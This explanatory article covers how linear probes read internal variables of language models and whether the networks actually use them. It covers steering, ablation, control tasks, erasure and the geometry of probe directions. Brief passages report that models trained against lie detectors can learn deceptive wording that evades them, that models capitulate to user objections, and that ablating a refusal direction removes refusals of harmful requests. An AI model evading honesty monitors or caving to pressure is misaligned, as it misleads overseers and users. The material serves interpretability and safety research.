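# When a Linear Probe Reads a Correlate Instead of the Variable a Network Uses

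## What does a linear probe measure, and what would it mean for the network to use it?

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal state to read off a property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a lion or whether a statement is true. Probes take little compute to fit and often score well, and they have become a common tool for studying large language models, the networks behind chatbots. A good score can be hard to interpret, because the internal state carries many features of the input at once. Some of these only correlate with the property the researcher is interested in, and a probe can score well by reading them even if the network doesn't use them.

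A language model processes text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token from the previous layer's lists. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, each activation has 1,600 numbers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares models whose activations have several thousand. Each activation in that paper is the sum of the numbers that first represent the token and whatever each layer so far has added. Later layers compute from this sum, so changing it can change the output.

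*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) includes a set of true and false statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". The model has processed the whole statement by the time it reaches the full stop, and replacing "France" with "Egypt" changes the activation there. That change may partly reflect that the statement is now false, but it certainly also reflects other things, such as the different country and the oddness of the text.

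The activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A *direction* is a vector of length one in that space. Researchers can read the activation's component along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. They can also push the activation along that direction by adding a multiple of it while the network runs. Single entries of the list rarely work as well for either purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that individual neurons seem to respond to several kinds of feature at once, so researchers now look for concepts in weighted combinations of neurons.

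### Fitting and scoring a probe

To fit a truth probe, a researcher collects a few hundred or a few thousand statements, labels each one true or false, runs the network on them and records the activation over each full stop. A fitting procedure then chooses one weight for every number in the activation. The probe is the weighted sum

readout = w · h + b,

where h is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant that sets the threshold. The *readout* is the number that the probe returns for one activation; above zero, the probe classifies the statement as true. Scaled to length one, w is a direction.

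The network stays fixed during probing. In an early paper on the method, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers and took care that the measurement never influenced the model.

A probe has to be scored on held-out statements, meaning ones that were not used to fit it. With thousands of weights and only hundreds of examples, some weighted sum will usually reproduce even meaningless labels, so success on the training statements means little. Researchers report accuracy, the share of held-out statements the probe classifies correctly, or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher readout than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

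Two methods of choosing the weights are common. Logistic regression adjusts them step by step until the readout, scaled to between 0 and 1, matches the labels as closely as possible. The mean-difference method, which Marks and Tegmark call "mass-mean", needs no search. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. The two methods sometimes give nearly the same direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, fitted both to positive and negative adjectives in the first layer of a small GPT-2 model, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. The directions can differ a good deal when some other feature varies within each class.

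Alain and Bengio use probes to ask whether part of a model contains information about some factor. A high held-out score shows that it does, but a linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum can extract that information. A later layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layers it is computed from, yet probes on later layers usually do better. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. All the information was already in the pixels, so the error fell because each stage made the information easier to extract with a weighted sum.

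The score doesn't show which feature accounts for the probe's success. A *correlate* is a feature that varies with the concept in the probe's training data but isn't the concept itself. Both recipes rely on the labels, and if truth and a correlate vary together in the training statements, the labels fit both. Sharkey and colleagues add that the number of dimensions makes such accidental matches a considerable risk. They recommend using a probe to generate hypotheses about what the network uses, then testing those hypotheses by intervening.

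### Testing use by intervention

A network *uses* a variable when its activations encode that variable and changing the encoded value alters what the network computes next. Researchers can test this by changing the value themselves. For the Paris sentence, a researcher can append "This statement is:" and check whether the model gives a higher probability to TRUE or FALSE. The researcher then changes the activation at the full stop, leaves the text the same, and checks the answer again.

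*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation, so that h becomes h + av. If v represents truth, then adding it while the model processes "The city of Paris is in Egypt" should move the answer towards TRUE. Steering does not require a fitted probe. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one activation from the other, scales the difference and adds it at a chosen layer. Tigges and colleagues tried their sentiment direction on the opening of a glowing film review. As they added larger negative multiples, the model's continuations became steadily more hostile, and the text stayed mostly coherent. However, a larger multiple changes more than the target concept and may move the activation to values that no real input produces.

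In *ablation*, the researcher removes the activation's component along the direction v, replacing h with h − (v · h)v, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. A variant sets the component to its average over some set of texts. If the model can no longer tell the France sentence from the Egypt sentence, its answer depended on that component. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying sentences from film reviews.

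An *interchange intervention* borrows a value from a second input. Let the France sentence be the base and the Egypt sentence the source. The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns it on the base with the component along v set to the value it took on the source:

h(base) + (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) v.

The rest of the activation still comes from the France sentence. If v carries the truth value that the model uses, the answer should flip from TRUE to FALSE. An interchange avoids the most extreme changes to the activation because the swapped-in value comes from a real input, but the combined activation may still be one that no text would produce.

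A cruder intervention replaces the entire activation, which helps identify which activations to study. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt that placed Toronto in Canada, saved its activations, and copied them one at a time into a run on the same prompt with Chicago instead of Toronto. The copies that moved the answer towards TRUE fell into three groups: over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. They thought the middle group likely represented whether the statement was true.

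All of these tests need a direction to start from. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds one by training on interchanges. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) freeze the network and perform interchanges along a trial direction (or a subspace of several dimensions) for many pairs of inputs. They compare each output with the one the concept predicts and adjust the direction by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. Their score is the share of interchanges that produce the predicted output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

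A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the basis matters. It computes a logical "and" with two hidden neurons, and a positive output means true. Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. If the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true), changing the first input to true should make the output true. But copying the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run gives an output of −0.26, which is still false. Undoing the rotation and copying the first coordinate instead gives 0.08, which is true. The network's variable for the first input therefore lies along a direction that combines both neurons.

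### Three properties of a direction

A truth direction ought to have three properties, and each needs its own evidence:

- **It predicts the concept.** Readouts along it separate true statements from false ones on held-out data.
- **Pushing along it changes behaviour.** When a researcher steers along it, the model's answers move.
- **It responds to the concept and to nothing else.** The readout moves when the truth of the statement changes, and stays put when anything else changes while the truth stays the same.

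*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first two properties. Prediction shows that the representation contains information about a concept, while a systematic effect of interventions supports the stronger claim that the model uses an internal variable tied to it. The last property needs separate treatment because "tied to it" is a loose phrase, and a variable can be tied to truth and still be something else. Ordinary held-out testing doesn't catch this, because held-out statements from the same source share the same correlates.

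An invented network shows how far the properties can come apart. It reads statements about cities and answers TRUE or FALSE. Its activation over the full stop has only four numbers:

- *t* is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false.
- *p* is +1 if the statement is probable as a piece of text and −1 if it is improbable.
- *y* is +1 if most earlier questions in the prompt had the answer TRUE and −1 if most had the answer FALSE, which has no bearing on the present statement.
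- *f* is a faint trace of truth: 0.05 times *t*, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 that follows no feature of the text.

The network answers TRUE when 2*t* + *y* is above zero, and does not use *p* or *f*. Since *t* outweighs *y*, it always answers correctly. In the probe's data, half the statements are true, and truth and probability agree in 90 out of 100 statements.

| Direction | Statements classified correctly | Adding 4 along it to false statements | What moves the readout |
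|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | 100% | every answer becomes TRUE | truth alone |
| *p* | 90% | no change | probability of the text |
| *y* | 50% | every answer becomes TRUE | earlier answers in the prompt |
| *f* | 52% | no change | truth alone, apart from noise |

Only *t* has all three properties. The direction *p* predicts truth well, but it responds to a feature other than truth, and pushing along it doesn't change the answer. Pushing along *y* turns every answer to TRUE, although *y* neither predicts truth nor responds to it. The direction *f* responds only to truth, but it barely predicts truth and has no effect on the answer. It can predict so poorly only because it is noisy, since a noiseless readout that responded only to truth would have to predict it.

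Different interventions on the direction *y* also give different results. Steering by 4 along *y* flips every false statement to TRUE, but ablating *y* changes no answers. An interchange along *y* changes none either, because it can only set *y* to +1 or −1, and neither value can outweigh *t*. Steering by 4 has an effect because it moves *y* outside the range of values the network produces.

A probe fitted to all four numbers would put its weight on *t*. If the researcher instead fits it at an earlier layer, where the network has computed *p* but not *t*, the best weighted sum relies on *p*, scores 90%, and looks like a decent truth probe. The same problem arises with real text. For the city statements, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a language model from Meta, assigned to the text. For the same statements with "not" inserted,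 the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates France the most probable country. A probe that had learned probability would do well on the plain statements and tend to get the negated ones backwards.

The distinction matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers often cannot check whether an answer is honest, but earlier studies decoded the truth from a model's activations even when its output was wrong, as *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes. Developers may therefore want to reward a model for honesty measured from its activations. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) proposes internal signals of truthfulness as a training reward, and Prasad and colleagues compute such a reward with probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. *Shaping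 & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a direction from logistic regression or a mean difference to penalise cheating. Such training favours whatever raises the score, which may not be the intended concept. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that models can learn careful wording that gets deceptive answers past a lie detector. In the invented network, a developer who mistook *p* for truth would reward the model for writing probable sentences.

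## Does a successful probe show that the network uses what it reads?

In the invented network, *p* predicted truth well, but the network didn't use it. Researchers who probed real language models for grammar ran into the same problem before truth probes became common. Their probes could identify a word's part of speech or a verb's tense with high accuracy, but experiments from 2019 onwards showed that this accuracy doesn't mean the network uses that information.

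### Probes that do the work themselves

A probe might score well because it has learned the task from its own training labels, relying little on what the network encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this in ELMo, a 2018 language model, using probes that assigned each word in a text one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, the paper introduced *control tasks*, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can reproduce them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

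A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which can compute more than a weighted sum, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe could memorise almost any labelling, so its success on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*. Although ELMo's second layer scored slightly below the first on real tags (96.6% against 97.2%), its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

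*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are an unnatural comparison. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. Even without this objection, selectivity is a property of the probe, so a selective probe is good evidence that ELMo's activations carry parts of speech in an accessible form, but ELMo may still not use them.

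### Properties that the task never needs

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. Their main task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. To make tense useless, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs. They trained a second network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs and fitted tense probes to both networks.

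The probes did about equally well. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy on the same type of network trained on all the pairs fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and accuracy still depended little on whether tense could help with the task.

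They sorted sentences using automatic tense labels that matched the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense verbs may have ended up in the past-tense set. An artificial task avoids this problem. The networks read two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and decided whether both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random, where it didn't affect the answer. A probe could still tell whether a string contained a *c* well above chance. Networks with fewer units kept less information about the *c* but did the task equally well, so larger networks may keep it partly because they have spare capacity and nothing in training forces them to discard it.

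Belinkov's 2022 review of probing classifiers discusses the difference between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. Showing that a model uses the decoded information requires an intervention.

### Erasing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from their context, and measured how much worse it then predicted words. To remove a property, they used iterative nullspace projection, which involves fitting a linear probe for the property, removing the probe's directions from the activations, and repeating with a new probe until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Removing many directions can worsen predictions regardless of what information they carry, so they also removed the same number of random directions for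 comparison.

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
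| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT depended on something in the part-of-speech directions. A probe could also read phrase boundaries easily (always guessing the more common label is right about 59% of the time), yet removing them did no harm. Across these five properties and a sixth, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

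However, these results concern BERT's last layer, and BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Removing the phrase information had a larger effect at some middle layers. They suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer uses them by the last. A finding that a property is readable but unused therefore applies only to the layer and task tested, and the network may use the property elsewhere.

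A large drop can also mislead, because the erased directions may contain correlates of the property. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output stage. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests but doesn't prove that the loss of that property can explain the drop. Retraining can also teach the model to work around the loss of something else.

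### Why a null result may mean nothing

Many later studies remove only the direction that the probe found. If behaviour stays the same, they conclude that the network doesn't use the variable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing this one direction often doesn't remove the variable.

Jiang trained small networks on tasks with a known internal state, such as how deeply a string of brackets is nested or whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. He ablated the probe's direction, then fitted a new probe to the ablated activations. The new probe was as accurate as the original. In a network that tracked nesting depth, for instance, both were 100% accurate. The information had survived in directions at right angles to the ablated one.

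This kind of redundancy can make ablation miss a variable that the network relies on heavily. Suppose the invented network held two copies of truth, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and answered TRUE when 2*t*₁ + 2*t*₂ + *y* was above zero, and that a probe read only *t*₁. Ablating *t*₁ would leave 2*t*₂ + *y*, which still gives the correct answer every time. A researcher would see no change in the answers and might conclude that the network ignored *t*₁, although both copies count equally towards the answer. Ablating both copies would leave only *y*, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

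Two pretrained language models behaved this way when Jiang erased the whole readable subspace with the iterative procedure that Elazar and colleagues had used. Their accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. In one of the models, a version of Mamba tracking whether a count was odd or even, ablating only the probe's single direction had reduced accuracy by 0.02%.

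A network can also rebuild information that a researcher removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at any of BERT's first seven layers while leaving the words visible, probes on later layers recovered all but about 6 to 13 points of their accuracy.

Jiang argues that a large drop in accuracy is inconclusive too. In the bracket task, ablating one direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but nesting depth remained perfectly readable. The drop therefore cannot show that the task needs nesting depth. It does show that the network reads the ablated component, so Jiang's objection seems weaker to me if that is the question.

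The check takes only one extra probe fit. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applies it to truth probes. After a single direction was ablated, the relevant bit was still fully decodable from the rest of the activation, so the paper classes its ablation result as uninterpretable rather than negative. But a refitted linear probe can miss the variable, because the network may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can read.

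### The readout-mediator angle

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) claim that language models do not use date information that a linear probe can read. They asked models questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 42% correctly. They fitted the probe to predict the day of the year, expressed as a position on a circle so that 31 December and 1 January are adjacent. The probe explained 98% of the variation in the date at layer 1 and 99.6% at its best layer.

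Ablating the probe's directions at layer 1 lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about as much as ablating random directions. Ablating a different four-dimensional subspace at the same layer lowered accuracy from 42% to zero. Fadnavis and colleagues call this second subspace the *mediator* because the computation seems to pass through it. They found it by modifying DAS, which ordinarily trains on interchanges, to search for directions whose ablation damages the answers.

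They then measured how far apart the two subspaces were. The *readout-mediator angle* starts with the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The procedure repeats this among the remaining directions at right angles to those already chosen, and averages the results. An angle of 0° would mean that the subspaces coincide. The average was 88°, which sounds decisive until one considers how much room there is in 2,304 dimensions. Two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space have an expected angle of about

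arccos √(*k*/*d*),

or 88.3° for planes in Gemma's activation space. So the probe was no closer to the mediator than a random plane would be.

A theorem in the paper connects the angle to ablation. Suppose that the output depends on the activation only through the mediator, that it changes at most *L* times as fast as the mediator's contents, and that the activations vary equally in every direction, with variance σ². Then ablating the probe's subspace changes the output by a mean squared amount of at most

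*L*²σ² Σ cos²θᵢ,

where the θᵢ are the angles between the two subspaces. At 88° each cos²θᵢ is about 0.001, so the effect has to be tiny. But real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a network may have other pathways to its answer. Fadnavis and colleagues accept that a direction can be perpendicular to the mediator and still affect the output. The ablations have to carry the argument.

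I find the ablations suggestive but not conclusive. Layer 1 comes just after the words "March" and "15th" enter the network, so later layers may be able to compute the day of the year from what the ablation leaves behind. LEACE, a method designed to erase everything linearly readable about a label, also had no effect on accuracy, which partly answers this objection. But the month and the day could still survive separately, and a later layer could combine them.

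The mediator also has problems. Its directions were chosen for the damage that removing them causes, so that damage is not independent evidence that they carry dates. Features close to the mediator at layer 1 respond to forms of the verb "to be". Ablating the mediator also raised the model's loss by 69 in one test. If that is an average per answer, the ablation did far more than remove the dates, since guessing blindly among the days of a year would give a loss of about 6. Still, the damage was fairly specific to dates, as accuracy fell 12.6 times as much on date questions as on 240 unrelated prompts.

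In Pythia 1.4B, a date probe explained 95.6% of the variation before the network was trained. This simpler result may be the paper's best evidence that a network doesn't necessarily use what a probe can read. An untrained network does no date arithmetic, but its activations preserve enough about the words in the prompt for a probe to recover the date.

Fadnavis and colleagues report similar gaps in three other models and on other tasks. On single-digit addition, ablating a perfect probe's directions had no effect, while ablating the mediator lowered performance by 68 points. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) gives a reason not to generalise from this to everything readable, because it found readable directions that overlap with those controlling the answer. It fitted 22-dimensional DAS subspaces to arithmetic problems and compared them with the directions that separate digits in the model's own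 output. For written addition at layer 43, the overlap was about 42 times what a random subspace would have. Removing the digit directions from the DAS subspace almost eliminated its control over the answer, while removing the same number of random directions left much of that control intact. However, these digit directions come from the model's output, not from a fitted probe.

### Does a better probe score help?

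Perhaps networks use the directions that strong probes find, but not those that weak probes find. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) offers some evidence for this. In the study, models answered trivia questions, and a simulated user objected to correct answers ("Are you certain about that?"). Sometimes the model then switched to a wrong answer, a behavior the paper calls capitulation.

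For each model, they computed a mean-difference direction between activations just before it switched and just before it stood firm. They compared these activations within each question so that the direction would not simply separate hard questions from easy ones. Before collecting any data, they set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 on held-out questions for a usable direction. They then ablated the direction at every layer in three models.

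| Model | AUROC | Correct answers switched before ablation | Change after ablation, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Ablating the highest-scoring direction removed about a quarter of the switches, and ablating the others had no detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction's score exceeds the threshold predicts whether ablating it will have any effect.

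Three models are too few to establish much. If scores and effects were unrelated, the largest effect would still fall on the highest-scoring direction one time in three. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B also includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction may matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's interval excludes a reduction that large, but Llama comes from a different model family, and 13% of its outputs in this experiment degenerated into repetition, with or without the ablation. Qwen2.5-14B, with a score of 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but Aamir and Bin Adil, who predicted no effect there, postponed the run to stay within their budget. Redundancy could also account for either null result.

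The study shows that a probe's statistical significance is a poor guide to whether the network uses what the probe reads. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.632, above the required 0.580 based on shuffled labels, but ablating it had no detectable effect.

The directions may also have picked up a correlate. Each question appeared once with each type of objection, such as a plain expression of doubt or an appeal to an expert, so a switched answer and a firm answer to the same question always followed different types of objection. A direction fitted to such pairs can partly reflect the wording of the objection. Aamir and Bin Adil fitted separate directions for each type and found that they pointed broadly the same way, so this concern is limited.

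### Directions that do carry behaviour

Other readable directions also have large effects on behaviour, as the sentiment direction of Tigges and colleagues did, and the best-known example is refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed directions in chat models by taking the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating one of these directions largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Aamir and Bin Adil used the same mean-difference method and ablation at every layer to study capitulation, but their result was much weaker. Arditi and colleagues chose among many candidate directions by testing how each affected behaviour, so their success doesn't show that a high probe score would have led them to the same direction.

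In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg fitted linear probes to read the contents of each square from the activations of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they pushed the activations along the probe directions to change a square from one player's piece to the other's, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The probes did well with the labels "mine" and "my opponent's" but poorly with "black" and "white", because the network represents the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

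Some directions affect a network's outputs but give little control over its answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight language models yes-or-no questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In at least 96.9% of cases, a linear probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported, while the models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. In one model, they took the main direction in which activations differed between a question and the same question with cause and effect swapped. Ablating this direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's outputs on the two versions, but moving the activation along it hardly changed the yes-or-no answers.

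Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction, but that the direction alone doesn't determine the answer. The ablation is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the direction in which two activations differ most tends to make the outputs more alike. Replacing the entire activation with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, so the layer contained enough information to change them.

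A single probe can also combine features that the network uses with features that it doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to separate the two in a truth probe. Ablating features that only the probe used shifted its readout by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for features that the model also used. But ablating the shared features changed the model's answers more, mostly from TRUE to FALSE. Ablating the 16 features best aligned with the probe's direction shifted the readout further but changed the answers much less.

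## Why can the best predictor be the wrong direction to push along?

Researchers often fit a probe and then steer with its weights, but the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best direction for changing it. A probe for truth has to separate true statements from false ones despite everything else that varies in the activation, so its weights depend on that variation too. The effect of a push depends on how later layers respond, and the probe's training data contain no information about that.

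### Two formulas for a direction

Let μ₊ be the mean activation of the true statements and μ₋ that of the false ones. The mean-difference direction is

Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋.

It uses only the two averages and ignores how widely the statements in each class spread around them.

The covariance-adjusted direction takes the spread into account. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each entry of the activation varies among statements of the same class and how each pair of entries varies together. For a probe with weights w, the average readouts of the two classes differ by w · Δμ, and the readouts within a class have variance wᵀΣw. A sensible measure of the probe's success is the gap in standard deviations:

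separation = w · Δμ / √(wᵀΣw).

To maximise this, take the logarithm and set its derivative with respect to w to zero:

Δμ / (w · Δμ) = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Both denominators are single numbers, so Σw has to be proportional to Δμ. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

up to a scale factor that makes no difference. The statistician Ronald Fisher published this discriminant in 1936. The inverse covariance acts like division by a variance. It lowers the weight on directions along which statements of the same class differ a lot and raises it on directions along which they hardly differ. If the activation varied equally in every direction, the two formulas would give the same answer.

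As Sadeghi and Becker explain, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹Δμ when there is plenty of data and the two classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. Under these conditions, no other readout has a higher AUROC. With fewer statements than dimensions, a logistic probe can often separate its training classes perfectly. It then tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, so Σ⁻¹Δμ only approximates the probes that researchers fit in practice.

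Marks and Tegmark treat the two formulas as versions of one probe. They apply the covariance adjustment only when they test the probe on the kind of statements they fitted it to, because the covariance may differ for other kinds.

### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they used linear classifiers to decode brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one channel records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size even though the signal never reaches the second channel, so a surgeon who used them to find the signal's source could cut in the wrong place.

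Haufe and colleagues call such weights a *filter*. They distinguish it from the signal's *pattern*, which lists how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. In the heartbeat example, the pattern is (1, 0). For a single readout, they prove that

pattern = Σₕw / (variance of the readout),

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the recordings, or in a language model of all the activations, with both classes together. Each entry of the pattern is therefore proportional to the covariance between that entry of the activation and the readout.

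Applying the formula to Fisher's weights, Σ⁻¹Δμ, gives a multiple of the mean difference, Δμ. The within-class covariance Σ contributes ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ, and the between-class covariance adds another multiple of Δμ. The covariance-adjusted direction is therefore a filter, and the mean difference is the pattern it detects.

Filters also tend to be less stable than patterns because they depend on the noise as well as the signal. Haufe and colleagues often got considerably different filters from the same person doing the same task in one session, while the patterns stayed fairly similar. Low cosine similarity between the weights of two truth probes is therefore only weak evidence that they respond to different variables.

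A pattern only summarizes correlations, so if two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern of one will include channels that belong to the other. Haufe and colleagues note that most of the methods they discuss can't separate such processes. Similarly, whether the mean difference is the truth direction depends on which other features vary in the data.

### An independent feature that overlaps with truth

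Marks and Tegmark describe a case where logistic regression misses the truth direction even though no other feature correlates with truth. The numbers here are invented to make their example concrete.

The activation has two entries. Truth moves it along t = (1, 0). How familiar the city is moves it along u = (0.6, 0.8), which isn't at right angles to t. Familiarity has nothing to do with truth. The activation is

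h = (truth) t + (familiarity) u + noise,

where truth is +½ or −½, familiarity has mean 0 and variance 4 in both classes, and the noise in each entry has variance 1.

Familiarity averages out of the class means, so the mean difference is (1, 0), which equals t. The within-class covariance is the identity matrix plus 4uuᵀ, which has rows (2.44, 1.92) and (1.92, 3.56). Its inverse has rows (0.712, −0.384) and (−0.384, 0.488). Multiplying the inverse by (1, 0) gives the adjusted direction, (0.712, −0.384), which is 28° from t.

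The negative second weight works like the subtraction in the heartbeat example. Because u overlaps with t, the first entry contains some familiarity, which makes truth harder to read from it. The second entry contains familiarity and noise but no truth, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the familiarity in the first. The adjusted direction separates the classes by 0.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for the mean difference. With Gaussian noise, these separations correspond to AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.67.

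Steering along the adjusted direction subtracts from the second entry, but there is no leak for the subtraction to cancel. Scaled to length one, the direction is (0.880, −0.475), which equals 1.24t − 0.59u, so a unit push raises truth by 1.24 and lowers familiarity by 0.59. A unit push along the mean difference raises truth by 1 and leaves familiarity unchanged, so it is more selective, even though the adjusted direction is the better probe.

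### A feature that varies with truth

In the second example, the two features are at right angles, with t = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), but the second feature is confounded with truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as one such feature. Beijing and China are closely associated, so for plain statements about cities, association tends to be high when they are true.

Suppose true statements average 1 higher than false ones on both features, so the mean difference is (1, 1). As before, the second feature has within-class variance 4 and the noise has variance 1. The covariance matrix then has 1 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

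The mean difference is now 45° from the truth direction, and a unit push along it raises truth and association by 0.71 each. The covariance adjustment divides the association entry by 5, which gives (1, 0.2), 11° from the truth direction. Association gets little weight because it varies a lot among statements with the same label and so predicts the label unreliably.

| Example | Direction | Angle from truth | Separation, in standard deviations | Effect of a unit push on truth | Effect on the other feature |
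|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent feature | Mean difference | 0° | 0.64 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Independent feature | Covariance-adjusted | 28° | 0.84 | +1.24 | −0.59 |
| Confounded feature | Mean difference | 45° | 0.82 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Confounded feature | Covariance-adjusted | 11° | 1.10 | +0.98 | +0.20 |

In the confounded example, the adjusted direction is both the better probe and the more selective direction to push along. It still relies slightly on association because this improves prediction. It separates the classes by 1.10 standard deviations, while a probe that read only truth would separate them by 1.00. Any procedure that maximises predictive success will use a correlate that adds information.

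The adjustment works better the more the correlate varies within each class. If that variance is s², the adjusted direction is (1, 1/(1 + s²)), which approaches the truth direction as s² grows. At s² = 0 it is (1, 1), the same as the mean difference. Every true statement then has one level of association and every false statement has another, so no method that uses only activations and labels can separate the two features.

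Better data would help more than a better formula. For example, "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false but has a high association. Adding enough such statements to make the average association equal in the two classes would return the mean difference to (1, 0). For this reason, Marks and Tegmark fit some of their probes to statements together with their negations.

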